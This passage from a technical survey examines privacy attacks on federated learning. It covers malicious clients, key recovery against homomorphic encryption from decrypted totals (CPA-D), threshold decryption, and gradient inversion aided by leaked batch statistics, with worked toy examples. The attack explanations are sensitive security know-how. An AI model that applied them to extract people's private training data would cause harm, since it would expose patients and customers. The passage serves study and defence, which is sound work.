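A large federation can make these attacks harder by diluting each client's contribution. In the calculation for the targeted class, adding 999 clients with 32 ordinary records each would reduce the target's share of the total from 76 to 0.3 percent. But a network's last layer has separate weights for each class, which can help the attacker separate the target's gradient from the rest. According to Gronberg and colleagues, the attack by Wei and colleagues has isolated and reconstructed records from updates combined over 1,000 clients. If several clients hold records of the targeted class, however, their gradients can blend together.

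The effect of noise depends on what the attacker wants to know. Hitaj and colleagues still obtained good images with a privacy budget of ε = 10 for each shared parameter. But under the simplest accounting, a participant that shares 10,000 parameters at that level has a total ε of 100,000 for a single epoch, which gives no meaningful protection. At ε = 0.01 per parameter, the attack failed because the shared model learned nothing the attack could exploit.

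Diana and colleagues tested much stronger noise, with ε = 1 for each record. On the Louisiana data, the accuracy of the attack on a client's returned model fell from 75 to 49 percent. On medical insurance data, where the attacker tried to identify smokers, it fell only from 96 to 94 percent. (The figures without noise are averages over all clients, and those with noise are for one client.) Noise that nearly hides any single record can still preserve the general relation between smoking and medical costs, which the attacker can use.

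Gronberg and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that differential privacy is ineffective against malicious clients. That can be true only for particular noise levels, or for secrets that the guarantee doesn't cover. Differential privacy limits how well an attacker can distinguish two datasets, and the limit holds for every starting model, including one that M has chosen. M can get closer to the limit by steering the model, but not past it, although further rounds raise the limit. A guarantee that protects single records doesn't hide a face that appears in all of a client's photographs. Hitaj and colleagues say that protecting each user's whole contribution would stop their attack, but in 2017 they didn't see how to build a practical system that did so.

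Random selection makes it hard for a single phone to attack. In the version of the attack that Gronberg and colleagues describe, the attacker submits its update in one round and needs the shared models from the next two. If the server selects 100 of 10,000 phones each round and sends the model only to those, the chance that it selects a particular phone three times in a row is one in a million. If the attacker controls 100 phones, the server selects at least one of them in about 63 percent of rounds, and in three consecutive rounds about a quarter of the time. A single update among 100 would still have to be very large to move the average much, and clipping would prevent that.

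Client selection protects less if the server sends the model to every client. BlindFL sends each new version to all clients, so an attacker needs to be selected only once to submit its update and can then watch the result. Selection offers no protection in a consortium of hospitals that all take part in every round.

Clients may also be easier to take over than the server. Wei and colleagues argue that operators usually guard servers heavily, and that attacks from the server fail if it handles only encrypted updates. In *Dealing Doubt*, Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024) call malicious servers and clients the realistic case and note that earlier surveys focused on honest-but-curious servers.

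A server that can see individual updates might reject suspicious ones. Wei and colleagues designed their attack to avoid this by blending the malicious update with an ordinary one, and they report that it worked against four robust aggregation rules. Diana and colleagues point out that secure aggregation makes such screening harder because the server can no longer inspect each client's update. Secure aggregation can therefore help a dishonest client while keeping updates from a curious server.

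## Encrypted updates and the decrypted model as an oracle

A dishonest client can learn about its peers because it receives the shared model in readable form. If clients encrypt their updates, the server can add them up without reading them, but someone still has to decrypt the total before training can continue. The standard security proof assumes an attacker who sees ciphertexts but no decryptions. Cryptographers have since shown that decrypted totals can reveal the secret key, and with it every client's update.

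### Adding numbers under encryption

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, and the additive kind allows sums. A toy version of the schemes in common use shows how it works. The secret key is 37, and all arithmetic wraps around at 10,000. To encrypt a number m, a client picks a random number a and a small error e, called noise, and sends a together with

b = 37a + 100m + e.

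Suppose A encrypts its gradient of −12 with a noise of 3, and B encrypts −6 with a noise of −1.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A's ciphertext | 4,321 | 8,680 |
| B's ciphertext | 2,050 | 5,249 |
| Sum | 6,371 | 3,929 |

The server adds up the columns without knowing the key. Someone with the key multiplies 6,371 by 37, which gives 5,727 after wrapping around, and subtracts this from 3,929. The result is −1,798, which is 100 times the true sum of −18, plus the total noise of 2.

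The noise protects the key, because without it anyone who knew A's gradient could work out 37a from b and divide by a. In real schemes the key, a and the noise are polynomials with thousands of coefficients, and security depends on how hard it is to find the key from many noisy pairs.

Schemes handle the −1,798 differently. BFV, an exact scheme, rounds it and returns −18. CKKS, an approximate scheme popular in machine learning because it handles decimals, returns −17.98. The difference hardly affects training, but it matters for security.

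### What a chosen-plaintext proof covers

*Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (Saengtong, Sinthong and Rattanavipanon, 2026) gives a typical proof for its system, pFedCKKS. The system is meant for groups of 2 to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, that each want a model adapted to their own data. A leader generates the keys and gives every client the same secret key. The server gets the public key, which can encrypt but not decrypt. In each round, the server averages the encrypted updates and returns the encrypted result to the clients, who decrypt it.

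The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a curious server could tell which of two candidate updates a client had uploaded. An attacker on CKKS could then submit those two updates in the chosen-plaintext game, present the challenge ciphertext to the server as the client's upload, and copy the server's guess. This would break CKKS, so if CKKS is secure in the game, no such server exists. The proof allows for some leakage, including the size of each client's dataset and who takes part in which round.

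The printed argument covers a single upload. In later rounds the clients train on an average that depends on that upload, so the attacker on CKKS would have to simulate their ciphertexts without knowing which candidate the upload contained. A longer proof can solve this problem by replacing the uploads with encryptions of zero one at a time, starting with the last, because no other upload depends on it.

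*Towards Quantum-Safe Federated Learning via Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) uses another version of the game, in which the attacker receives two random gradients instead of choosing them. This definition is weaker, but the proof would also cover chosen gradients because it shows that ciphertexts look random whatever they contain. However, the parameters the proof requires are too demanding for practical use, so the paper relies instead on estimates of how difficult known attacks would be.

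Both proofs concern an attacker who never sees a decryption. Neither proof bounds what a client can learn from the average it decrypts, or covers the case where the server sees that average too.

### An attacker who also gets decryptions

In 2021, Li and Micciancio showed that decrypted results from CKKS can reveal the secret key. In the toy scheme, suppose the server learns that the sum decrypts to −17.98. It multiplies this by 100 to get −1,798 and subtracts the result from 3,929, which leaves 5,727. The server knows that 5,727 is 6,371 times the key modulo 10,000, so it can divide by 6,371 to recover the key, 37, without knowing either client's gradient.

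CKKS is secure in the ordinary chosen-plaintext game, so Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger one, usually written CPA-D.

1. The challenger flips a coin to get a secret bit.
2. The attacker submits pairs of messages. The bit decides whether the challenger encrypts the first or the second message of every pair.
3. The attacker names computations on the ciphertexts, such as adding them up, and the challenger carries them out.
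4. The attacker can ask for the decryption of any ciphertext from steps 2 and 3, provided that the first and second messages would give the same result.
5. The attacker guesses the bit.

The attacker can't ask for the decryption of a ciphertext that it made up or altered itself. If it could, no additive scheme would be secure, because the attacker could add 1 to an encrypted challenge, ask for the decryption and subtract 1.

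If decryption always returned the exact answer, the attacker would learn nothing from step 4, since it could calculate the answer from its own messages. So cryptographers at first thought that exact schemes such as BFV were safe. Checri, Sirdey and colleagues (2024) then found a key-recovery attack on the basic forms of BFV and two other exact schemes, BGV and TFHE.

Attacks on exact schemes work by causing decryption errors. In the toy scheme, suppose the attacker has an encryption of 0 with a noise of 3. If it adds 16 copies together, the noise grows to 48, and the total still rounds to 0. With 17 copies the noise is 51, more than half of 100, so the total rounds to 1. The attacker knows the answer should be 0, so it can infer that the original noise was 3, subtract it and find the key by division. Designers can prevent this by making decryption errors negligibly rare, but this usually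 requires larger ciphertexts.

### Splitting the key among the clients

The clients in pFedCKKS already have the secret key, so they learn nothing new about it by decrypting the average. But each client could also decrypt any other client's update it obtained. Threshold schemes avoid this by splitting the key. Suppose the key is 37, split into 21 for A and 16 for B. To decrypt the sum, A multiplies 6,371 by 21 and reveals the last four digits, 3,791. B does the same with 16 and reveals 1,936. These add up to 5,727, which lets the clients read the total without either knowing the key.

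This puts the clients in nearly the same position as the attacker in the CPA-D game, because they know their own updates and see the decryption of an honestly computed total in every round. Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González (2026) therefore argue in *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* that the ordinary chosen-plaintext game is adequate for a server that sees only ciphertexts, but not for clients who decrypt together. If the clients share the result with the server, the server sees decryptions too.

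Bendoukha, Sirdey and colleagues (2025) adapted the attacks on exact schemes to federated learning in *Unveiling the (in)Security of Threshold FHE-Based Federated Learning*. They recovered the key of the encryption that protects the aggregation, and found that either the server or a single client could do this with very little effect on training or the final model. In the toy scheme, a provoked error changes the total by only one unit, which suggests why such an attack can be hard to notice.

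A server that has the key and has kept the ciphertexts can read every update that clients encrypted under that key. A client with the key would also have to obtain the other clients' uploads, which is easy if the uploads are on a public board, as in AnoFel, but harder if each client has a private connection to the server.

The usual remedy is smudging noise, which each client adds to its part of the decryption. Some noise is necessary in any case, because without it anyone who saw A's 3,791 could divide it by 6,371 and get A's share of the key. Checri and colleagues conclude that, without smudging noise, threshold versions of BFV, BGV and CKKS are insecure in the CPA-D game.

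The added noise also has to hide the noise already in the ciphertext. Under a common rule, its standard deviation should be 2^(λ/2) times that of the existing noise, where λ is the security parameter. For λ = 128, this is a factor of 2⁶⁴. To keep the total readable, the clients have to use much larger numbers, which can double the amount of data they send.

Checri and colleagues expected this to be especially bad for CKKS's precision. For plain averaging, however, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues found that CKKS did about as well as BFV. With 16 clients and a model of 1.6 million parameters, key generation, encryption, aggregation and decryption took about 3.9 seconds in total on a laptop processor.

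Clients decrypt a new total in every round, so a proof for one round isn't enough. *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) extends its proof from a single round to a whole training run by showing that the decryption shares that an honest client reveals over all its rounds look random to the attacker. The proof assumes that the attacker follows the protocol and controls a fixed group of clients that is too small to decrypt.

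*Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) shows how to avoid the very large noise. Each client encrypts under its own secret key, so it knows the noise in its own ciphertext. If clients A and B use the same *a* with the keys 21 and 16, their ciphertexts add up to an encryption under 37. During decryption, the clients jointly cancel their original noise and replace it with fresh noise of ordinary size, which contains no information about the original ciphertexts. The method works only for averages and similar sums, and the clients have to store their noise until the end of the round. The proof covers an honest-but-curious server that colludes with all but one of the clients.

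### A server that never receives a decryption

At the end of their proof, Saengtong and colleagues call CPA-D "not applicable in our setting" because the server never has access to decryptions. This is correct under their assumptions. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues likewise find ordinary chosen-plaintext security sufficient if all clients share a key, nobody colludes with the server and the server never learns the result.

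They also point out that the server doesn't need the total. Researchers first developed private aggregation for sensor networks, where only the aggregator needs the total. In federated learning, the clients need it for the next round, and the server can coordinate the training without reading the model.

However, the objection assumes that nobody colludes. If one client gives the server the secret key, the server can decrypt every update it has received, without a CPA-D attack. In a consortium of 100 hospitals, an intruder would have to break into the server and any one of the hospitals. Splitting the key would prevent this, but then the clients would decrypt without knowing the key, and CPA-D would apply.

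A client could also expose the key by accident. Suppose a hospital publishes the averaged model, or sends it to the server's operator for testing. If the numbers are precise enough, the server can compare them with its own encrypted copy and recover the key, as it did from −17.98 in the toy scheme. Publishing −18 instead would have been safe, but the hospital may not know that the last few digits are sensitive.

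### Requiring both candidates to give the same output

The decrypted total reveals information even if the encryption is perfect, so a security definition has to account for it. Step 4 of the CPA-D game does this by allowing a decryption only if both candidates give the same result. The functional-encryption games handle permitted outputs the same way.

This condition is much stricter when training lasts several rounds. In the one-parameter example, (2, 5) and (1, 7) are a valid pair for A's record in the first round but not in the second, because their gradients then differ. If B's data stay the same, only (−2, −5) remains interchangeable with (2, 5).

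More pairs remain if B's data can change too. For example, the clients get the same totals in every round whether A holds (2, 5) and B holds (1, 4), or A holds (1, 2) and B holds (2, 6). The definition then protects which client holds which data. It gives no guarantee for two datasets that lead to different models, which include most of the pairs that matter to a patient who wants to know whether a hospital's participation will expose her record.

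The condition also assumes that equal results decrypt to the same value. With an approximate scheme they may not, because two computations with the same exact answer can leave different noise in the last digits. A proof that compares only the exact totals would not account for these differences.

### Charging for a limited number of answers

The alternative is to let the outputs differ and add the resulting advantage to the bound, as AnoFel does with γ. In *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026), this added term depends on the number of answers the attacker receives.

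In HE-OFT, each client starts from the same public model and trains a small final layer, called the head, on its own data. It encrypts the change to the head and uploads it once. The server combines the uploads into a shared head that nobody decrypts. To use it, a client sends an encrypted query. The server computes the answer under encryption, and at least t clients together convert it so that only the client that asked can read it. The answer is a single label, such as the topic of a news article. On five tasks, accuracy was between 61 and 79 percent, compared with 20 to 48 percent for clients training alone.

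The privacy game resembles AnoFel's dataset game, with an attacker that controls t − 1 clients, one fewer than decryption requires. Part of the game still relies on equal outputs. HE-OFT publishes the size of each dataset and a choice between two ways of using the head, so both datasets must agree on these. For the labels, there is no such requirement. If each client may ask Q queries, the attacker's advantage is at most

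negl(λ) + δ((t − 1)Q),

where δ is the advantage it can get from that many labels, on a scale from 0 to 1/2.

Returning only labels greatly increases the number of queries needed to copy the head. If the system returned the score for every class, a client could calculate the whole head from 769 answers, one more than the number of features. With labels only, Kanpak and colleagues found that a client needs three to five queries per parameter to make a copy that agrees with the head 90 percent of the time. A head for four classes has 3,072 parameters, so the copy would take about 9,200 to 15,400 queries. If each client is allowed 1,000 queries and nine of ten collude, they have 9,000, nearly enough for a copy.

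The quantity δ measures how much an attacker learns about someone's data, not whether the attacker can copy the head. Kanpak and colleagues proved that the labels give an attacker no more advantage than the head itself would. They then gave a simulated attacker the head and had it guess which records had been in the training data. It did no better than chance, scoring between 0.49 and 0.53 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5.

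But those tests used ordinary records, whereas the game lets the attacker choose both datasets. Suppose only one bank has customer messages about lost cards. The attacker could choose one dataset that labels these messages correctly and another, of the same size, that labels them all as refund requests. A few queries about lost cards would probably reveal which one the bank used, so δ would be close to 1/2 however small the allowance.

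The query limit also has to protect the key. The smudging noise in the HE-OFT software is only eight times the noise of a fresh ciphertext, far below the level required by the 2^(λ/2) rule. Kanpak and colleagues acknowledge that their proof therefore doesn't cover the configuration they measured, and describe an attack on it. A client sends the same query repeatedly. The server's result is identical each time, but the clients add new smudging noise, so the average of many answers approaches the value without smudging. A client that colludes with the server can calculate the key from this value.

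The attack takes about 81σ² repetitions, where σ is the standard deviation of the combined smudging noise. With ten clients, that is roughly 500,000 repetitions, which would take almost 11 months at the fastest reported speed of 56 seconds per query. A colluding server could save most of that time by reusing its result, so slow computation is not a dependable defence.

Kanpak and colleagues require the system to reject repeated queries, and recommend raising the smudging noise to 2²⁵. The number of repetitions the attack needs grows with the square of the noise, so it would then need around 10¹⁷. A noise level of 2²⁵ is still lower than the rule requires, but all 150 answers they tested were correct. HE-OFT can tolerate this much noise because it needs only enough precision to identify a label, whereas a system that decrypts a whole model would lose accuracy.

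Finally, the privacy bound assumes an honest server, because clients can't tell from a ciphertext what they are helping to decrypt. In the toy scheme, a dishonest server could present A's ciphertext as the sum, and the clients would decrypt it to −12. For a simple sum, the server could publish all the encrypted updates so that clients could check the result by repeating the addition. In HE-OFT, a checker would have to repeat the entire computation for every query, or the server would have to prove that it had computed the result correctly.

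### Adding privacy noise before decryption

Label queries don't help clients who want the model itself. In *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*, Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026) keep the model encrypted during training, so even the clients training it can't read it. When clients want to check progress, the server copies the model, adds privacy noise to the copy and sends it to them for decryption. Training continues from the version without noise.

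They compared this with a noise-only design, assuming that all clients but one collude. In the noise-only design, the colluding clients see the model in every round, so they can subtract their own updates and noise to get the honest client's noisy update from each round it took part in. With encryption, they see only the noisy copies of the combined model.

The experiment used handwriting samples from 188 people. Training used 100 of them, with 5 selected in each of 500 rounds. An attacker tried to tell which of two people's data the honest client held, and the researchers estimated ε from the attacker's success. At the higher of two noise levels, releasing only the final model gave an estimated ε of 4.32 and a test loss of 1.09 (lower is better for both), compared with 7.26 and 2.37 for noise alone. At the lower noise level, the estimated ε was 6.02 when only the final model was released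 and 8.43 when the clients inspected the model in every round, compared with 9.13 for noise alone.

A better attack could raise these estimates. The researchers also ran the training without encryption, because they needed 4,000 runs and encrypted training of a single small network can take a week. In a separate simulation, the errors that encryption would introduce reduced accuracy only slightly.

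The comparison changes if the server colludes too, because it knows the noise it added and can subtract it. Yıldırım and colleagues suggest that all the clients contribute encrypted noise instead, but the colluding clients can subtract their shares, which leaves only the honest client's. The table shows how much noise then covers the honest client's contribution in one decrypted model if all clients have equally large datasets, where σ² is the noise variance in the noise-only design.

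| Design | Who colludes | Variance of the remaining noise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | All other clients, with or without the server | σ² |
| Encryption, server adds noise | All other clients | 5σ² |
| Encryption, server adds noise | All other clients and the server | 0 |
| Encryption, all clients add noise | All other clients and the server | σ²/20 |

The noise-only design exposes the honest client about 25 times in 500 rounds, and 25 independent observations with noise variance σ² reveal roughly as much as one with variance σ²/25. The last design in the table therefore offers about the same protection as noise alone if the clients decrypt only the final model, and much less if they inspect the model in every round. Yıldırım and colleagues consider server collusion unlikely because large, regulated institutions usually run the servers, and all their estimates of ε depend on that assumption.

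## Gradient inversion with leaked batch statistics

In gradient inversion, an attacker who has one client's update tries to recover the training data by searching for inputs that would have produced the same gradient. In some of the best-known demonstrations, the attacker also had leaked batch statistics, which are the means and variances of the private batch's activations inside the network. Researchers disagree about how often real clients reveal these statistics and how well the attack works without them.

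### Searching for data that match a gradient

Ligeng Zhu and colleagues introduced the attack in 2019. It runs as follows.

1. The attacker fills a batch of the right size with random pixels and guesses the labels.
2. It computes the gradient of the shared model on this made-up batch.
3. It compares the result with the client's gradient and adjusts the pixels to bring the two closer.
4. It repeats this thousands of times.

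If θ stands for the model's parameters and (x*, y*) for the private batch, the attacker looks for the x and y that minimise

d(∇L(x, y; θ), ∇L(x*, y*; θ)) + αR(x).

Here L is the model's error, d measures the distance between two gradients, R penalises unrealistic images and α weights that penalty. Ligeng Zhu and colleagues used straight-line distance and no penalty. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues compared the directions of the gradients instead and penalised large differences between neighbouring pixels, because photographs are mostly smooth. Their attack recovered a single high-resolution photograph, or small images from batches of up to 100.

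A perfect match doesn't always identify the data. In the one-parameter example, every record on a curve gives the gradient −12. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, different batches can share a gradient. ResNet-18, an image-recognition network common in these experiments, has about 11.7 million parameters. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the theorem applies to batches of 78 or more. In practice, the search usually fails at much smaller batch sizes because it settles on a poor match.

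### Why the statistics narrow the search

Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network to make training more stable. For each channel, which holds one feature of the images, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the whole batch and replaces every value x with

x̂ = (x − μ)/σ.

After normalising its inputs, a batch normalisation layer multiplies the result by one trainable number and adds another. It also keeps running averages of the batch means and variances. The layer normalises with the current batch's statistics in training mode and with the running averages in inference mode, which is meant for using a finished model.

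Suppose a network normalises its input first, and a batch of two images has the values 2 and 6. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 2, so the values become −1 and 1. A batch with the values 10 and 30 also becomes −1 and 1. If the labels are the same, every later layer does the same calculation for both batches, and their gradients are identical in every round. An attacker with only the gradients can't tell these batches apart, but one who also knows that the mean and variance are both 4 can work out that the values are 2 and 6.

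One mean and one variance reveal much less about a larger batch. However, ResNet-18 normalises 4,800 channels, so its batch statistics consist of 9,600 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values. For a batch of one, there are about three times as many statistics as unknown values, although many of the statistics reveal overlapping information. For a batch of 16, there are about a fifth as many statistics as unknown values.

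The attacker also needs the batch statistics to reproduce the client's gradient calculation. If it normalises its guesses with the wrong statistics, even a perfect guess gives the wrong gradient.

### The 2021 critique

In the 2021 evaluation that also tested InstaHide, Huang and colleagues found that the software of Geiping and colleagues gave the attacker the private batch's exact statistics and true labels. Federated learning doesn't require clients to reveal either. Ligeng Zhu and colleagues had earlier avoided the need for batch statistics by testing a network without batch normalisation. GradInversion, an attack published after Geiping's, inferred the labels, but its main results still relied on known statistics.

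Huang and colleagues reran Geiping and colleagues' attack on ResNet-18, assuming that clients released only the final running averages from training. When the attacker normalised its guesses with these averages, the reconstructions were poor. A better method normalised each guess with its own statistics and penalised differences between those statistics and the running averages. This recovered a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images with some loss of detail, but produced nothing recognisable when attacking a single ImageNet photograph.

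They measured the loss on 50 CIFAR-10 images with LPIPS, a score for how different two images look, where 0 means identical. The attacker knew the labels in all these tests.

| Batch size | Statistics | Average LPIPS | Best LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Known | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 16 | Withheld | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 32 | Known | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 32 | Withheld | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The average loss is modest compared with the variation between individual images, whose scores typically varied by about 0.1. Another table in the same evaluation gives 0.45 instead of 0.41 for the first row, which would halve the loss at batch size 16. The best reconstructions worsened more than the average ones. Batch size had a larger effect than the statistics. With everything known, the average score was 0.19 for a single image and 0.45 for a batch of 16.

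Huang and colleagues published reconstructed images but no scores for the case where the attacker isn't given the labels. The reconstruction of a batch of 16 was visibly worse when the attacker had to search for labels and images together.

However, Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) explain in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* that labels are often easy to infer. For one image, the gradient of the last layer's bias for each class is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. If the model predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the second class is correct, the gradients are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3, and the negative one identifies the correct class.

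These numbers are summed over the batch. Suppose an untrained model gives each of 16 images a 0.1 probability of showing a cat, for a total of 1.6. If the summed gradient for "cat" is −1.4, the batch contains 1.6 + 1.4 = 3 cat images. The attacker doesn't know the total, but several methods estimate it, some by running the model on made-up data.

Huang and colleagues objected that the methods available in 2021 couldn't count repeated labels, which are unavoidable when a batch has more images than there are classes. The newer methods largely overcome this limitation. The attacker needs only the counts, because it can assign the labels to its blank images in any order.

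Huang and colleagues recommended using batch normalisation, keeping the batch statistics private and avoiding batches smaller than 32. Keeping the statistics private doesn't help clients whose networks have no batch normalisation, because the attacker can imitate their calculation without any statistics.

### Recovering statistics from running averages

Many clients do send running averages, because the averages are part of the model. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, designed an attack for such clients. After each training step, the client updates a running average by the rule

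new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × batch value.

*From Research to Reality* (Valadi, Åkesson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a server can reverse this rule after a single step. The batch value is 10 times the new average minus 9 times the old one. If the server sends a running mean of 5 and gets back 4.9, the mean of the private batch was 49 − 45 = 4. The variance can be recovered the same way, with a small correction for the number of values.

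A shared running average therefore reveals the exact batch statistics if the client has taken one step. After two steps, the new average is 0.81 times the original one, plus 0.09 times the first batch's value and 0.1 times the second's, so the server can recover only a weighted sum of the two batch values.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues built the updated averages into the attacker's copy of the network and penalised guesses whose statistics differed from them. The search started from the average of a public collection of chest X-rays. They tested the attack on nine simulated clients that trained ResNet-18 to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Eight clients had between 8 and 512 images and used batches of four or eight. The ninth trained on one image in one step.

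Only the ninth client leaked its data, meaning that the reconstruction was more similar to the original than the starting picture was. Among all the clients' images, the closest match to the reconstruction was the one the ninth client had trained on. Geiping and colleagues' attack, which didn't account for the changing statistics, failed even on this client. Hatamizadeh and colleagues concluded that clients with realistic amounts of data and many training steps are not at high risk.

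In later rounds, the reconstructions from the other clients began to look like real X-rays, but none matched a training image. A realistic reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of a leak, since the model and the starting image can supply the general appearance of a chest.

Valadi and colleagues report a serious error in the published code, which computes the mismatch between the gradients in a way that keeps it from influencing the search. They attribute the results mainly to the penalty on the statistics. If they are right, the experiment provides little evidence about gradients, but it shows how much the statistics of a single X-ray can reveal by themselves.

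### The 2025 feasibility study

Valadi and colleagues wanted to know when gradient inversion threatens real projects. They describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which patients would return to hospital after heart failure. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive data that gradient inversion could expose, and the providers did not extend the project.

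The study's attacker is an honest-but-curious server that sees a client's update and knows the true labels. For each setting, the researchers sampled five batches, ran 100 trials with different batches and attack settings, and kept the reconstruction most similar to the original. When clients withheld their statistics, the attacker tried those of other batches from the same data distribution and kept whichever worked best. A real attacker has no original for comparison, so it would find it harder to choose the best result.

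Clients may compute their updates in inference mode, as most earlier studies assumed, or in training mode. In training mode, they may share their running averages of the batch statistics or keep them private.

The mode matters even if the attacker knows the statistics, because it changes the gradient itself. Let g be the error signal that reaches a normalised value x̂ during training. The signal that continues to the earlier layers is

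- g/σ in inference mode, and
- (g − mean(g) − x̂ · mean(g·x̂))/σ in training mode, where the means run over the batch.

In the example with the values 2 and 6, suppose the error signals are 3 and 1. With the same σ of 2, inference mode passes on 1.5 and 0.5. In training mode, mean(g) is 2 and mean(g·x̂) is −1, so both signals become 0. This happens because any two different values normalise to −1 and 1, so a small change to either would not affect the model's error. In larger batches the signals usually don't become 0, but each one depends on all the images, which makes the search much harder.

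Valadi and colleagues tried many times to reconstruct images in training mode using the exact statistics and the client's own gradient calculation, but consistently failed. They then designed an attack that penalises guesses whose statistics differ from the client's. Its success depended on the architecture.

| Model | Training mode, averages withheld | Training mode, averages shared | Inference mode |
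|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normalising before each convolution | Succeeds | Succeeds | Presumed to succeed |
| Standard ResNet-18, normalising after each convolution | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| YOLOv8-nano | Fails | Fails | Fails |

On the first network, the reconstructions were almost perfect when clients shared their averages, and several images were still partly recognisable when they didn't. On the standard version, only vague patterns appeared. Both networks were slightly wider than usual, which makes attacks easier. In a separate test in inference mode, widening another network, ResNet-32, made the images recovered from a batch of 16 much clearer.

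The pictures are the main evidence for the table because the similarity scores are less useful. Valadi and colleagues used SSIM, which normally gives identical images a score of 1, yet their almost perfect reconstructions scored 0.054. The partly successful ones scored 0.040, slightly below the 0.041 for the standard network with shared averages, where the attack failed.

YOLOv8-nano is a small commercial-grade model that locates objects in photographs. Attacks on the original model produced uniform grey images even in inference mode. The researchers replaced many of its components with simpler blocks that have skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers. They could then recover parts of a photograph in inference mode. A version that normalised before each convolution still resisted the attack in training mode.

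They conclude that attacks in training mode succeed only on shallow, wide networks that have skip connections and normalise before each convolution. The 2025 text suggests that normalising each image separately may be safer because it uses no shared batch statistics. But avoiding batch statistics is not enough to make a network safe. In an expanded version of the study, the most vulnerable of the selected models was Swin-T, an image-recognition transformer that normalises each image separately.

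### Realistic training and its exceptions

Most demonstrations assume that the client puts all its data into one batch and takes one training step. Clients usually take many steps before sending an update, so the update mixes gradients from several versions of the model. Du and colleagues tested the effect of extra steps on four CIFAR-10 images. The LPIPS score, which is higher when the reconstructed images look less like the originals, rose from 0.019 with one step to 0.123 with two and 0.252 with eight.

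Du and colleagues consider images scoring above 0.1 unrecognisable, while Huang and colleagues describe reconstructions with an average score of 0.45 as visually similar to the originals. The scores evidently can't be compared between the two studies, but within each study they can show whether a change helps or hurts the attack.

Du and colleagues also rank the assumptions that attacks make on a scale from 0, for information any server has, to 5, for a malicious server that changes the model. They put batch statistics at 4. They found that attacks worked well only on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, and often missed important details. For example, one reconstruction showed the outline of a clock but not the time. They call gradient inversion "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible", partly because even compressing the gradients can stop it.

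They also found that the attacks worked only early in training, whereas the X-ray reconstructions of Hatamizadeh and colleagues became clearer in later rounds. The two results may be compatible, because the X-ray attack relied heavily on batch statistics and started from a chest image.

Zhu and colleagues tested nine attacks in a simulated federation where clients trained on several batches before sending their updates. Many of the attacks worked on a single gradient but performed poorly on these updates. The most successful one required the server to insert extra layers into the model, which made the model much less accurate. They concluded that none of the attacks could effectively breach clients' data in realistic conditions, even without defences.

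However, these studies mostly tested attacks that search for matching images. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, calculate the images directly. Their attack applies to networks whose first layer is fully connected and uses ReLU. As in the attacks by malicious servers, if only one record activated a neuron, dividing two of that neuron's gradients gives the exact record. In an honestly trained network, this happens by chance for some neurons. The attacker recovers those records and subtracts their contributions from the other neurons' gradients. If two records activated a neuron and one has been subtracted, the attacker can then recover the other.

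This attack recovered between 94 and 100 percent of the ImageNet photographs in batches of up to 128, along with their labels. The server didn't change the model or need any batch statistics. However, the client had to send the gradient of a single step, and the network had to begin with a fully connected layer, while most image-recognition networks begin with a convolution. Training-mode batch normalisation in later layers would probably also interfere, because a record's contribution would then depend on the rest of the batch.

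*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) uses fully connected layers to narrow an ordinary gradient-inversion search. If several records activate a neuron, the same division gives a blend of them, with weights that add up to 1. With enough of these blends, the attacker can search only combinations of them. For 16 CIFAR-10 images, this can reduce the number of unknowns from 49,152 to 240. The attack gets from the gradient the kind of help that earlier attacks got from leaked statistics.

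The negative results for images don't carry over to text. Text consists of a limited set of tokens, so *DAGER*, an attack on language models, can test candidates instead of adjusting pixels. *TIGER* (2026) also targets language models and assumes only an honest-but-curious server. According to Bouros and Liavas, it combines information from several layers and is more robust to privacy noise.

### Whether a definition should grant the statistics

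Whether clients send their batch statistics depends on the protocol. A gradient doesn't contain the batch's means and variances, but a client that returns its whole local model usually includes the running averages of them. Huang and colleagues cite two federated methods that keep batch statistics local. Secure aggregation can also hide a single client's averages if it covers them as well as the weights.

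Even if clients don't send the statistics, an attacker may be able to estimate them from similar data, such as the datasets of clients it has compromised. Larger batches make the statistics easier to estimate but the individual images harder to separate. Valadi and colleagues found that attacks worked best on medium-sized batches when clients withheld their averages.

A cautious security definition could always give the attacker the exact batch statistics, so that a proof would hold whether or not the clients sent them. But this makes the definition harder to meet. In the example, the batches (2, 6) and (10, 30) give the same gradients, so the attacker's advantage is 0. If the attacker also learns the batch's mean, which is 4 or 20, the advantage rises to the maximum of 1/2.

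The definition could exclude such pairs by requiring both batches to have the same statistics, as functional-encryption games do for permitted outputs. It would still cover the batches (0, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 4), which both have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2. But it would not protect the statistics, which can reveal a lot about a small batch. If a batch contains a single X-ray, thousands of leaked statistics might be enough to reconstruct it.

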